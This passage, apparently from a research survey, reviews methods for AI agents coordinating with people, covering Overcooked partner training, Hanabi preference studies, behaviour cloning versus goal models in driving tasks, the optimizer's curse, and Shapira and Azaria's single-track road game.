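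2. For each set, train a pair of players together. One learns to raise the hidden utility and the other learns to raise the game score.
3. Keep the partners whose behaviour differs most, and add an equal number that simply pursue the game score, for a pool of 36.
4. Train the final agent with partners from this pool to achieve the highest game score.

The second step already drops the assumption of a shared goal by giving the two players different utility functions, which makes the game general-sum. The kitchen's rules still award the team a single score, but the partner no longer has to care about it.

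The final agent is still trained only to maximize the score. It cooperates with tomato lovers because tomato soup also earns points. Yu and colleagues also tested it with scripted partners, including one that kept putting dishes on the counters. In Coordination Ring, their agent scored 115 with this partner, while the other agents scored between 94 and 107. The score counts soups, so if the partner really wanted counters covered in dishes, the agent had become better at making soup despite that wish, rather than at helping with it.

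Yu and colleagues also prove that some hidden utility can account for any fixed policy a person might follow. This makes the method very general, but the result is little help in learning what people want. A utility of zero for everything would satisfy the theorem, since a person with nothing to gain has no reason to depart from any policy.

How much the hidden preferences helped depended on the agent's partner. In onion-only kitchens, with stand-ins based on Carroll and colleagues' recordings, the new agent scored slightly higher than the best alternative in one kitchen and about the same in the other two. With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes into pots in Distant Tomato, the new agent scored 277.9, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 15.6 and the other two agents scored 20.1 and 23.3. Tests with the stand-ins could not have revealed this difference, because the recordings contained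 no tomatoes.

Sixty volunteers, divided into groups for five kitchens, then tried the agents. They first played however they liked and ranked the agents by helpfulness, clearly preferring the one trained with hidden preferences. Then the researchers told them to score as highly as possible. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, teams with the agent trained with hidden preferences averaged 383 points, and teams with the other agents averaged 317 to 324. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot someone had started with tomatoes, which it did 1.4 times a game. But with people who preferred onions, it scored 340, against 344 for Fictitious Co-Play.

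These results support a limited version of Azaria's argument. In Distant Tomato, leaving out people's goals did not hurt the Fictitious Co-Play agent's performance with people who preferred onions, but hurt it a great deal with a scripted partner that insisted on tomatoes. In Many Orders, the new agent did better even when people were trying to score as highly as possible. The other agents tended to ignore the middle pot, so part of the new agent's advantage may have come from seeing more varied behaviour in training. The method also worked without an explicit goal model. The agent trained with partners that had many different preferences, and learned to respond to the behaviour each preference produced.

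### Partners from a generative model

A pool of 36 or 96 partners is still small. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a generative model to produce new partners during training. The method, GAMMA, starts with records of games between simulated players, between people, or both. One neural network, the encoder, compresses a player's behaviour in a game into 16 numbers that can capture traits such as style and skill. Another, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far.

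After training, the decoder can act as a partner. The researchers draw 16 numbers at random, and the decoder plays a whole game in the style those numbers describe. Numbers that fall between those of two recorded players can produce a partner unlike either. The agent then learns to score by trial and error, with a new partner in every game. In a version meant for playing with people, the researchers adjust the model with a small set of human games, average the numbers the encoder gives those games, and draw new partners from near that average.

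Eighty people played one-minute games in two difficult kitchens. Counter Circuit is an onion-only ring in which cooks can also pass things over the counter, and Multi-strategy Counter adds tomatoes. These were the average team scores for seven of the nine agents:

| How the agent's training partners were made | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 34 |
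| Fictitious Co-Play, through GAMMA | 58 | 65 |
| population selected for varied actions | 76 | 64 |
| the same population, through GAMMA | 81 | 88 |
| imitation of people | 54 | 85 |
| human recordings, through GAMMA | 60 | 78 |
| varied population and human recordings, through GAMMA | 91 | 93 |

The generative model more than doubled the Fictitious Co-Play agent's score in Counter Circuit without any new source of behaviour. Combining simulated and human games performed best in both kitchens, although its lead over a simple imitation of people in Multi-strategy Counter was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The model can only produce variations on the behaviour in its data. Another population in the study never used tomatoes, and an agent trained with partners generated from it didn't learn to use them either.

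The imitation of people did much better than Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the reverse of the 2021 result. This may be partly because Liang and colleagues had 15 recorded human games for Counter Circuit, compared with five for Strouse and colleagues, and built their Fictitious Co-Play pool from 8 agents instead of 32. Neither study settles whether human data is better than simulated variety, since the answer seems to depend on how much of each the researchers use and on how many ways there are to play.

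### Working out a partner's strategy during play

An agent trained with many partners may settle on one compromise policy that works tolerably with everybody and never learn to adapt to each partner. In their signalling game, Ni and colleagues found that the more Alices a single Bob trained with, the more trouble it had adapting to a new one. They instead group partners who play well with one another's teammates and train a specialist agent for each group. During a game, a network estimates the partner's immediate intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the system uses that estimate to choose a specialist. This approach did better than a single agent in Overcooked with simulated partners.

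Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested a related method, TALENTS, with people. It too compresses game records into a few numbers, then sorts them into clusters, each representing a type of partner. The agent gives every cluster a weight. After each action by the partner, it updates the weight of each cluster c and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

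new weight of c = old weight of c × (probability that c gave to the action)^η

Here η sets how quickly the agent learns. The agent then takes a small share α of the total weight and spreads it equally over all the clusters, which lets it switch clusters sooner if the person's strategy changes. Suppose there are two clusters, η is 1, and each action is three times as likely under one as under the other. After 20 actions that fit cluster A, the odds against cluster B are about 3.5 billion to one. If the person then switches to B's strategy, B takes the lead after 21 more actions without sharing, but after only four with α at 0.02.

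In an online study with 119 participants, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or with a single agent trained on a whole population. Participants also rated TALENTS as more fluent to work with and more trustworthy than the single agent. In simulation, though, TALENTS scored 28 in the Forced Coordination kitchen, while the single agent scored 70. Li and colleagues suspect that preparing for many kinds of partner hurts performance when the kitchen allows only one division of labour.

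A cluster is a pattern of behaviour, so TALENTS can respond to someone who keeps washing dishes without modelling whether they like doing it or think nobody else will. That may be enough for coordination within a four-minute game.

### Slow reactions instead of different goals

People may differ from self-play partners because they have different goals, or because they pursue the same goal with slower reactions and less precise perception. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) build training partners based on the second possibility. They argue that inventing preferences for simulated people builds in the designer's biases, whereas researchers can measure reaction times. In their game, one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters, so they can only land it together.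 Each simulated partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and has to pause before its next action. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt.

In a pilot with 20 people flying alone, the limited partners played more like people than the unlimited ones did. On a measure combining 22 features of play, the limited partners were 4.1 units from people and the unlimited ones were 7.4. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.2 units apart. The limits made the partners' side-thruster presses almost exactly as long as people's. But people favoured one side when steering, and the limited partners did so much less. Reaction times therefore account for some peculiarities of human play, while others may come from habit or preference.

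Agents trained with these partners did about as well with unfamiliar simulated partners as the strongest alternatives did. Simmons and colleagues have not yet run their main study, in which 100 people will play with the agents. The study will also test whether cross-play between programs predicts how well agents work with people, as much of the field assumes.

That test is overdue, because many Overcooked results still depend on a small number of recordings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026) evaluates its agents with stand-ins for human players, fitted to the games that Carroll and colleagues released in 2019. Each stand-in is fitted to five recorded games, or three in the Forced Coordination layout. Yu and colleagues had already found that such stand-ins reproduce only a narrow part of what people do.

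### Team scores and stated preferences

Even a perfect forecast of the team's score would not show whether the person was happy with the agent. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people served about as many soups with the agent trained on human data as with the one trained in an ordinary population, but they clearly preferred the agent trained on human data (p = 0.003). Liang and colleagues point out that a person can make up for a bad partner by doing the work themselves, which keeps the score up and hides their frustration. In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent trained with GAMMA on human recordings scored slightly lower than the one trained with a plain imitation, but people rated it higher.

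In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues studied this gap directly in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, comparing two of the best Hanabi agents available. Other-Play was a learning agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions. In earlier work it had averaged 24.1 points with a copy of itself, 22.5 with agents from other training runs, and 15.8 in a small test with people. SmartBot followed handwritten rules, including conventions common among human players. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more.

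Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.71), but people preferred SmartBot on almost every question, including trust, teamwork and how well they understood its intentions. They generally viewed Other-Play negatively. A study of this size can't show that the agents were equally good, and many participants were experienced players who may have missed being able to use their usual conventions. It does show that people can firmly prefer one teammate over another even when the scores don't clearly differ.

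A larger experiment supports this. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play with eight Hanabi agents, one of which chose its moves at random. Even with such a bad player in the group, the score only weakly predicted people's preferences. Other measures did better, including how varied an agent's actions were, how well it played with other programs, and how often it made a plainly wrong move, such as throwing away a card it knew it could play.

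These findings don't necessarily mean that people cared little about winning. Someone may want a high score and also want to understand their teammate, contribute something and avoid watching obvious blunders. A shared score measures only the first of these. Researchers are starting to measure the others more carefully. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used the card game Hanabi to help validate questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems, with 94 people playing with another person, a rule-based agent and a learning agent.

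Siu and colleagues hope that designers can eventually build measures like theirs into an agent's training reward. That could produce teammates that most people like better, but the agent would still have the same idea of a good partner no matter who it was working with.

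## Predicting people's actions without modelling their goals

Some of the Overcooked agents trained with a behaviour model fitted to recordings of people. Recording people's actions is often easier than finding out their goals, and a behaviour model doesn't require a theory of how people make decisions. But the agent uses the model to plan new behaviour, and the recordings may not show how people respond to it.

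### From recordings to a plan

The simplest behaviour model counts past actions. In fictitious play, a 1951 method that Albrecht and Stone describe, each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as they have so far. The van on the narrow road used such a count when it relied on the 5 percent figure. Its makers could improve the model by counting separately for different situations. Suppose 60 of 1,000 recorded meetings involved a fast car, and 48 of those cars drove on, compared with 2 of the 940 slower ones. The van should then wait for fast cars and go ahead of slow ones, which raises its average reward from 23.5 to about 29.

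Finer counts soon run out of data. Three bands of speed, 24 hours of the day, four kinds of weather and two directions of slope make 576 groups, with fewer than two meetings in each. One remedy is to borrow from similar situations, using a measure of similarity that the designer chooses. A neural network learns its own way of generalising. It takes a description of the situation and returns a probability for each action, and training adjusts it to raise the sum

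Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is everything observed up to step t, aₜ is what the person did next, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the network gave to that action. Researchers call this behaviour cloning.

Traffic recordings show where a car went but not what the driver did. The method in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) infers which actions would reproduce the recorded motion in a simulator, then replays them to work out what each driver could observe. Rounding the actions to a fixed set shifted cars sideways by about 0.1 metres, so the method puts each car back on its recorded path after every step to stop the errors from adding up.

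The agent can then plan with the finished model:

1. The designers put the model into a simulator, where it chooses the person's actions.
2. The planner tries out a plan many times and averages the agent's reward.
3. It repeats this for other plans and keeps the best one, which is the agent's best response to the model.
4. In the real interaction, the agent takes the first action, observes what the person does and plans again.

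### Learning without a model of the person

Model-free reinforcement learning skips the prediction. The agent tries actions and keeps an estimate of what each one earns, which it updates after every attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. With the drivers in the original recordings, the van's estimates would settle near 23.5 for driving on and 10.5 for waiting. The van would make the right choice without working out how many drivers drive on. In longer tasks, the estimate also includes the value of the situation that the action leads to. The method treats the person as part of the environment, like the weather or the road surface.

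Learning this way can do harm, since a hundred attempts at driving on would include about five crashes. The estimates also depend on the agent's own rewards. After the hospital opens and 20 percent of drivers drive on, the van should wait. But if it is carrying a patient and going first is worth 60, driving on is better, at 28 against 12 for waiting. A van with a behaviour model can work this out at once because the other drivers have not changed, while a model-free van has to learn new estimates.

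Designers often combine the two methods by training a model-free agent in simulation, with a behaviour model in place of the person, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked. This avoids real crashes, but the agent learns to adapt to the behaviour model, including its errors.

### How small errors grow

Imagine a model that predicts the wrong action on one step in a thousand, as long as the situation resembles those in the recordings. In the worst case, its first wrong action takes the simulated person into an unfamiliar situation, and every later prediction is wrong too. With error rate ε and T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most

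ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

At ten steps a second, this allows about 1.3 wrong steps in five seconds and 5 in ten seconds, so doubling the time roughly quadruples the errors. A model that recovered immediately after each error would average 0.05 errors in five seconds and 0.1 in ten.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit of the same order, εT², on the extra error of a program that copies an expert, and points to problems where the error does grow that fast. Its remedy is to let the program act, ask the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, and retrain it on all the data so far. If a single mistake never adds more than u to the total error, the extra error then grows roughly as uεT.

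*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that training with the logarithmic formula above can reduce the growth in errors from quadratic to linear, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the network can represent that policy. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially when actions vary smoothly, as steering does, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. Data that covers a wide enough spread of situations avoids the problem, and predicting several actions at a time reduced it in the paper's simulations.

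These results assume that the copy acts in the same surroundings as the original. A model of a driver has a further problem, because the van is part of the driver's surroundings, and the purpose of the model is to help the van drive differently. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much this can matter. If the planner solves its own problem perfectly, the extra cost of its plan compared with any other plan is at most

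(c₁ + c₂)/2 × H × ε

Here ε is the model's average error on the recorded situations, and H grows with how far ahead the agent looks when scoring a plan. c₁ is the largest ratio between how often the new plan reaches a situation and how often the recordings contain it, and c₂ is the same ratio for the other plan. If the van cuts in front of a car once in 10,000 recorded steps but once in 100 steps under its new plan, c₁ is at least 100. If the recordings contain no such case, the formula gives no guarantee. Planners tend to choose plans that lead to situations the recordings rarely or never contain, which is one source of overestimation bias.

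Ross and Bagnell recommend repeatedly collecting new data, half from the agent's current plan and half from a source that covers good behaviour, such as an expert. An agent could also detect when its situation is unfamiliar. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a program that copies an expert but abstains when conditions have changed too much. A van that detects such a change could fall back on worst-case braking.

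### The merge experiment

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares a goal model, a behaviour model and model-free learning for human–robot interaction (HRI) on a single driving task. The agent drives in the middle of three lanes. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so it has to move left. A simulated driver starts behind it, in either the middle or left lane. The agent can let the driver pass and merge behind, or merge in front and make the driver slow down. Merging in front earns a higher reward because the agent loses less time, but an agent will plan to do this only if it expects the driver to make room.

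The simulated driver planned a few steps ahead to get the best total of five features: distance from the other car, position in the lane, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. It also knew the agent's plan. The goal model made exactly the same assumptions and had to learn only the weights θ that the driver gave to the features φ. For each plan u that the agent considered, it predicted

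response(u) = the driver's plan with the highest total of θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The agent then chose the u that earned it most, given that response. The behaviour model used a neural network instead. The network took the recent movements of both cars and the agent's plan, and returned the driver's plan. Both models started with recordings of the driver alone on the road, and then received data on how the driver reacted to another car:

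| Method | Data on interaction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| goal model | the driver near a car at constant speed ("off-policy") | merged in front; highest reward |
| behaviour model | the same | no improvement |
| behaviour model | the driver's reactions to the agent's own driving, collected repeatedly ("on-policy") | no improvement |
| behaviour model | on-policy data mixed with examples of the best possible driving ("idealised") | reached about the same reward with roughly ten times the data |
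| model-free | trial and error | far lower reward, with several orders of magnitude more data |

The goal model did better even before it had any interaction data. The two models made very similar predictions, but the behaviour model's prediction barely changed when the agent's plan did. Its data covered only a driver with nobody to react to, so the planner treated the driver as someone who would not slow down if the agent moved in front. The goal model included the driver's wish to avoid collisions, which implied that the driver would brake in that situation.

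On-policy data did not fix this, because the agent started out believing that it could not influence the driver. It therefore always merged behind, and its new recordings never showed a driver making room. The idealised data solved this problem by including the drives of a planner that knew exactly how the driver would respond, but no real designer has such a planner. Even with this data, the agent let the driver pass first on average, although Swamy and colleagues report that its reward caught up.

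The model-free result is less informative because that method had to learn how the cars moved, while the other methods were given this information from the start. Swamy and colleagues also chose a widely used algorithm over more data-efficient ones.

The agent's reward gave no weight to the driver's reward, so modelling the driver's goals didn't make the agent considerate. It used its model of the driver's wish to avoid a crash to push in front.

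### Drivers who broke the assumptions

Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways. One driver had blind spots, one looked only one step ahead, and one swerved away if the agent angled even slightly towards its lane. Another panicked and stopped when a car came close behind. An "aggressive" driver tried to get just in front of the agent's car instead of avoiding it.

When both models learned from the new drivers, the goal model usually did better at first. The behaviour model caught up in most cases but never overtook it, even with idealised data. The goal model's advantage was partly luck. It predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than they did, so the agent merged in front. The agent planned only a short way ahead, and over that distance an accurate prediction would have made the merge look like a bad idea. Over the whole drive, merging in front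 produced a higher reward. The wrong prediction made up for the short planning range, but on another task the two errors could just as easily have made the result worse.

The researchers also took the models trained on the original driver and tested them with each new driver, without retraining. The goal model generally transferred better. Several of the new drivers were slower, which made the merge that the goal model kept recommending easier, while the behaviour model predicted poorly in the unfamiliar situations. With two of the other new drivers, both models did about as well as before.

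All of these drivers were programs. In the first comparison, the goal model also had a perfect description of how the driver made decisions, which no designer has for real people. The researchers picked this task because influencing the driver mattered in it. In an earlier version, the agent came up behind a driver to make the driver move out of the way, and most wrong predictions still led to the right plan. The researchers also note that the goal model might have become stuck too if its early training had given no weight to avoiding collisions.

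The off-policy data was also unusually uninformative, because it showed the driver only near a car that kept a constant speed. Recordings from a real motorway contain many examples of people merging in front of one another, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that such data might replace the idealised examples. The experiment therefore shows that a behaviour model can fail badly without examples of the response it has to predict, but it is weaker evidence that such models generally need ten times as much data.

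### Do goals save data?

The merge experiment fits Azaria's claim about data, and so does *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, a study of real behaviour by Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025). They recorded traffic at a zebra crossing in Leeds and selected 34 meetings, each between one pedestrian and one vehicle. They fitted a cloned model to these meetings and compared it with simulated road users that learned to earn rewards for getting across quickly and safely. Some versions of the simulated road users also had human perceptual limits (noisy eyesight) or motor limits (walking faster took effort, and the driver's acceleration changed only gradually).

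| Model | Misfit to real behaviour (lower is better) | Average error in position |
|---|---|---|
| behaviour cloning | 3.92 | 5.92 m |
| goals only | 3.57 | 5.17 m |
| goals and limited eyesight | 3.28 | 4.60 m |
| goals and limited movement | 3.19 | 5.61 m |
| goals and both limits | 2.42 | 2.87 m |

The model with goals alone did only slightly better than the cloned model. Most of the improvement came from adding what Wang and colleagues knew about human eyes and legs. They also wrote the goals by hand, including a penalty for drivers who failed to yield, whereas the cloned model had to learn everything from 34 encounters, so the models did not have the same information. They fitted and tested the models on these same encounters, so the study doesn't show how well any of them would do at another crossing.

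*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* provides evidence against Azaria's claim. In its method, a language model writes many short Python programs that could have produced the actions seen so far. The method then gives more weight to programs that predicted those actions correctly, and uses the best ones to predict what comes next. It was up to 50 percent more accurate from few observations than the methods it was compared with, which included behaviour cloning and a system that inferred beliefs and goals. In one of the two test environments, the behaviour came from ten handwritten scripts, which favours a method that looks for scripts, but it also predicted real people's actions more accurately than the other methods. Some of its programs come close to stating a goal, such as carrying toys to chairs, though none contains a utility function.

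Built-in structure, such as goals, scripts or the limits of the human body, seems to reduce the amount of data a model needs. Azaria's claim is plausible for a plain neural network, but too strong for behaviour models in general.

### New situations and new people

Azaria claims that a model that leaves out people's goals can't easily generalise when those goals change. The economists Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested a similar claim on real choices in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They predicted the guaranteed sum of money that people considered as good as a lottery ticket. They compared two models based on utility with two general machine-learning methods, training them on some groups of people and testing them on others.

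For most groups, the machine-learning methods were slightly more accurate at predictions within the group, but the utility models were more reliable at predictions for a new group. Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error by the best achievable error for the new group. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, one of the utility models, and 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Both models could come close to the best achievable error, but the random forest's bad cases were much worse.

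However, the groups had often seen different lotteries, and the difference almost disappeared when the researchers used only groups that had seen the same ones. The machine-learning methods had trouble with new questions but little with new people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reviews this result alongside a similar one on cash payments to families, and concludes that researchers need more evidence to know how widely it applies.

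This supports a different claim from Azaria's. Knowing that people pursue goals helped when the situation changed but their preferences stayed roughly the same. If their preferences change, a goal model that still uses the old ones is wrong too. The aggressive driver was Swamy and colleagues' clearest test of changed goals, and the goal model predicted that driver badly. When people's goals change, a goal model has an advantage only if the agent can find out what the new goals are.

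### The case for behaviour models

A wrong goal model stops improving at some point, however much data it gets. On the narrow road, a model based only on how drivers value time and safety cannot predict who will wait, but counting how often drivers wait when heading uphill and downhill would reveal the convention of giving way to traffic coming uphill. Designers could add the convention to the goal model only if they knew about it. This is why Swamy and colleagues expect behaviour models to overtake goal models in general, given enough data from the right situations, even though this didn't happen in their own experiment.

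*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) studied driving, where companies can collect a great deal of data. It started with networks that predict how road users will move and adapted them to drive a car. In tests where the car's actions affected what happened next, the number of failures fell as a power law in the computing power used for the initial training. Better prediction of recorded traffic went along with better driving. This is evidence against the idea that errors in unfamiliar situations must ruin behaviour models, at least for a car that drives much as people do.

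Realism is still an unreliable guide to how useful a human model is for training an agent. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents trained with a range of human models on two tasks, motorway driving and taking an object from someone's hand. Standard measures of how closely a model resembled human data did not consistently predict how well the agent trained with it performed. Even when the researchers knew the exact mix of behaviour an agent would be tested on, training it with a different mix sometimes worked better. One possible reason is that realistic traffic contains few of the difficult moments an agent needs to practise. The people in the tests were also models, so these results don't show how the agents would do with real people.

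A designer can start with one approach and shift to the other. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker program that first models its opponent as playing an equilibrium policy, then gradually shifts towards the frequencies it observes. The van could start with a goal model in the same way. Suppose the goal model predicts that 30 percent of drivers will drive on, and the designers give this prediction as much weight as 20 observed meetings. If 1 of the first 10 drivers drives on, the combined estimate is (6 + 1)/30, or 23 percent. After 1,000 meetings in which 50 drove on, the goal model has little effect, and the estimate is 56/1,020, or 5.5 percent.

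### A behaviour model that takes the goal as an input

Another combination gives the behaviour model the person's goal as well as the situation. The model predicts π(a | s, g), the probability that a person with goal g takes action a in situation s. Designers can train it like an ordinary behaviour model if they know the goal behind each recording. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) trains a navigation program of this kind and tests it on pairs of starting point and destination that were absent from its training data.

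If the agent doesn't know a person's goal, it can average over the possibilities. For the van,

P(drives on) = P(hurried) × π(drives on | hurried) + P(not hurried) × π(drives on | not hurried)

In the original recordings, this is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0, or 5 percent. When the hospital opens, the designers only have to raise the share of hurried drivers to 20 percent for the van to start waiting. But the model still doesn't cover a third kind of driver, such as one who is showing visitors the view and would rather go last. A network that takes a list of utilities as input, instead of a label like "hurried", is more likely to predict correctly when a person's goals are unfamiliar, provided the list covers what that person cares about.

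Azaria proposes a model of the person with two levels. The upper level represents the person's goals and has to be learned from real human data. The lower level takes those goals and the agent's actions, and chooses what the person does. Because it is given the goals, the lower level can also train in simulation. This would help with the van that always pulls in when a car keeps coming. A model fitted only to the old recordings, even one that takes goals as an input, would keep predicting that unhurried drivers wait, whereas a lower level trained against the new van would learn to drive on. However, too much training in simulation could make the lower level less human, since self-play agents in Overcooked and Diplomacy became skilled but played less like people.

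*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses the same kind of model for a different purpose. Its agent has no task of its own and doesn't try to work out which goal a person has. It uses the model to estimate how well the person could achieve each of many possible goals, and it tries to keep people able to achieve a wide range of them. The modelled people respond to the situation that the agent's past actions have created, but not to the agent's policy itself. For the model to predict that regular drivers take advantage of a van that always yields, the designers would therefore have to include the drivers' experience of the van in the description of the situation.

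## Overestimated plans and giving weight to the person's outcome

An agent that chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward tends to earn less than predicted, even when its predictions are right on average. One response is to make the agent more cautious, for example by adding noise to the model. Shapira and Azaria instead had the agent aim partly for the person's reward, and the agent's own score went up.

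### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose an agent compares two plans that are both worth 20 points, and its estimate of each is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 points too low. It picks the plan with the higher estimate. That estimate is 25 unless both estimates are too low, which happens one time in four, so the agent expects 22.5 points on average and gets 20. With ten such plans, it would almost always estimate at least one at 25.

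The same thing happens in general. Let vᵢ be the true value of plan i and eᵢ an estimate of it that is right on average. If k is the plan with the highest estimate, then

average of eₖ ≥ highest vᵢ ≥ average of vₖ

The first step holds because the highest estimate is never below the estimate for the truly best plan, and that estimate equals the plan's true value on average. The second holds because no plan is worth more than the best one. The overestimation bias is the gap between the two ends.

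*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three plans that are all worth zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates then averages 0.85. With 30 plans, it would average about 2.

The bias is smaller when one plan is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three plans whose true values are evenly spaced. If the values are one standard deviation apart, the planner finds the best plan 73 percent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54. If they are three standard deviations apart, it finds the best plan 98 percent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.07. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

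Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The planner pulls each estimate towards what plans of that kind are usually worth, and pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable:

corrected estimate = m + s²/(s² + σ²) × (e − m)

Here m is the average value of such plans, s is how much their true values vary, and σ is the typical size of the error. If m = 10 and s = 1, a plan that looks like 13 with a typical error of 3 drops to 10.3. A plan that looks like 12 with a typical error of 0.5 drops only to 11.6, so it is now the better choice.

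An agent that deals with people rarely knows σ, because recordings can't show how wrong its model is in situations they don't contain. It may also compare thousands of policies instead of 30, which tends to make the bias larger.

### The single-track road game

*A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (Shapira and Azaria, 2021) compared predicted and actual scores in a game with people. The board has two rows of six squares. The upper row is the road, and the two players start at opposite ends of it. A player on the road can advance, stay or move down to the lower row, where the only options are to stay or move back up. The lower row is therefore useful only for letting the other player past. The players choose their moves at the same time. Reaching the far end earns 30 points, every step before that loses 1, and a crash takes 100 from each player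 and ends the game. The crossing takes at least five moves, so the best possible score is about 25.

The game has an equilibrium in which one player always advances and the other makes way, and another in which the roles are reversed. Few people played either role consistently. The researchers recruited 470 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and 446 finished both the game and a short survey. Each person played once.

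The first games paired people with four simple agents. One always advanced, one gave way, one advanced unless the person was in its path, and one moved at random. Shapira and Azaria used these games to build a behaviour model by counting. A situation s consisted of both players' current positions and their positions one step earlier, which show who is moving where. The model's probability that a person takes action a was

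P(a | s) = (times people took a in s + 1) ÷ (times people acted in s + number of actions available)

If four people had reached a situation on the road and all had advanced, the model gave advancing a probability of 5/7 and each of the other two actions 1/7. If nobody had reached it, the model gave all three actions equal probability.

The agent then worked out the value V of every situation, assuming that it would keep choosing the best-looking action from there on:

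V(s) = max over the agent's actions of Σ P(a | s) × (reward + 0.999 × V(next situation))

This calculation finds the best policy if the behaviour model is accurate. The researchers also varied what counted as reward. The agent maximised

β × u(A) + (1 − β) × u(H)

where u(A) is the agent's score, u(H) is the person's, and β is the agent's own-weight. At β = 1 the agent cares only about its own score, and at β = 0 only about the person's. These were the average scores for three planners and two of the simple agents:

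| Agent | Agent's predicted score | Agent's actual score | People's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner, β = 1 | 14.47 | −5.33 | −6.03 |
| planner, β = 0.5 | 12.34 | −2.35 | −4.09 |
| planner, β = 0.13 | 7.55 | 15.87 | 17.12 |
| gives way | −14.41 | −2.29 | −0.86 |
| always advances | −6.21 | −16.27 | −18.40 |

The selfish planner had the highest expected score, but its actual score was almost 20 points lower. The planner with β at 0.13 had an expected score about half as high and scored more than any other agent (p < 0.01). It was the only agent to average above zero, and people also scored highest with it.

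The model's prediction was too low for one of the two simple agents and too high for the other. Another selfish planner shows the effect of selection more directly. It used a cruder behaviour model that ignored the previous positions and predicted 13.63 points for its plan. The finer model, built from the same games, predicted only 0.51 for the same plan, which earned −6.34 with people. Much of the plan's apparent value came from errors in the model used to choose it.

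People could react to the agent's moves during a game, but each person played with it only once. The shortfall therefore doesn't depend on people learning over many games how to take advantage of the agent.

The averages depend heavily on crashes. If a safe crossing earned about 20 points, the actual scores would be consistent with a crash in roughly one game in five for the selfish planner and one in thirty for the planner with β at 0.13. With people spread evenly over the eight agents in the comparison, the two planners would differ by about ten crashes.

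### Why the weight helped

Shapira and Azaria's explanation is that people depart from a behaviour model mostly in ways that raise their own score. These departures harm a plan that depends on people acting against their own interests, but help a plan that serves those interests. In their 2022 paper, Shapira and Azaria add that people may return a favour, or take revenge on a selfish agent even when doing so hurts their own interests.

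Another, more mundane explanation is that lowering β makes the agent more cautious about crashes. Each player loses 100 points in a crash, so a crash counts as −100 in the agent's objective whatever β is, while a delay that affects only the agent counts in proportion to β. Suppose giving way delays the agent by five steps. For the selfish planner, this delay counts as 5 points, so it presses on if doing so adds less than about 4 percent to the risk of a crash. At β = 0.13 the delay counts as 0.65 points, and the limit falls to about half a percent. A designer could also make a selfish agent more cautious by raising the crash penalty.

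The comparison included no agent that would let us tell these explanations apart. Caution alone was probably not enough, since the simple agent that gave way averaged −2.29. The successful planner also used the behaviour model to decide when and where to make room.

In the survey, people rated the successful planner as more generous than the selfish one (5.14 against 4.20 on a seven-point scale) and less aggressive (3.30 against 4.82). They also found it less predictable, which could matter on a real road.

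### Setting the own-weight

The value 0.13 came from a rule:

β = (1 − ρ)/2

Here ρ is the correlation between the agent's and the person's scores in the recorded games. β is 1 in a zero-sum game, where ρ is −1, and 0.5 when the scores are uncorrelated. A β of 0.13 means ρ was about 0.74.

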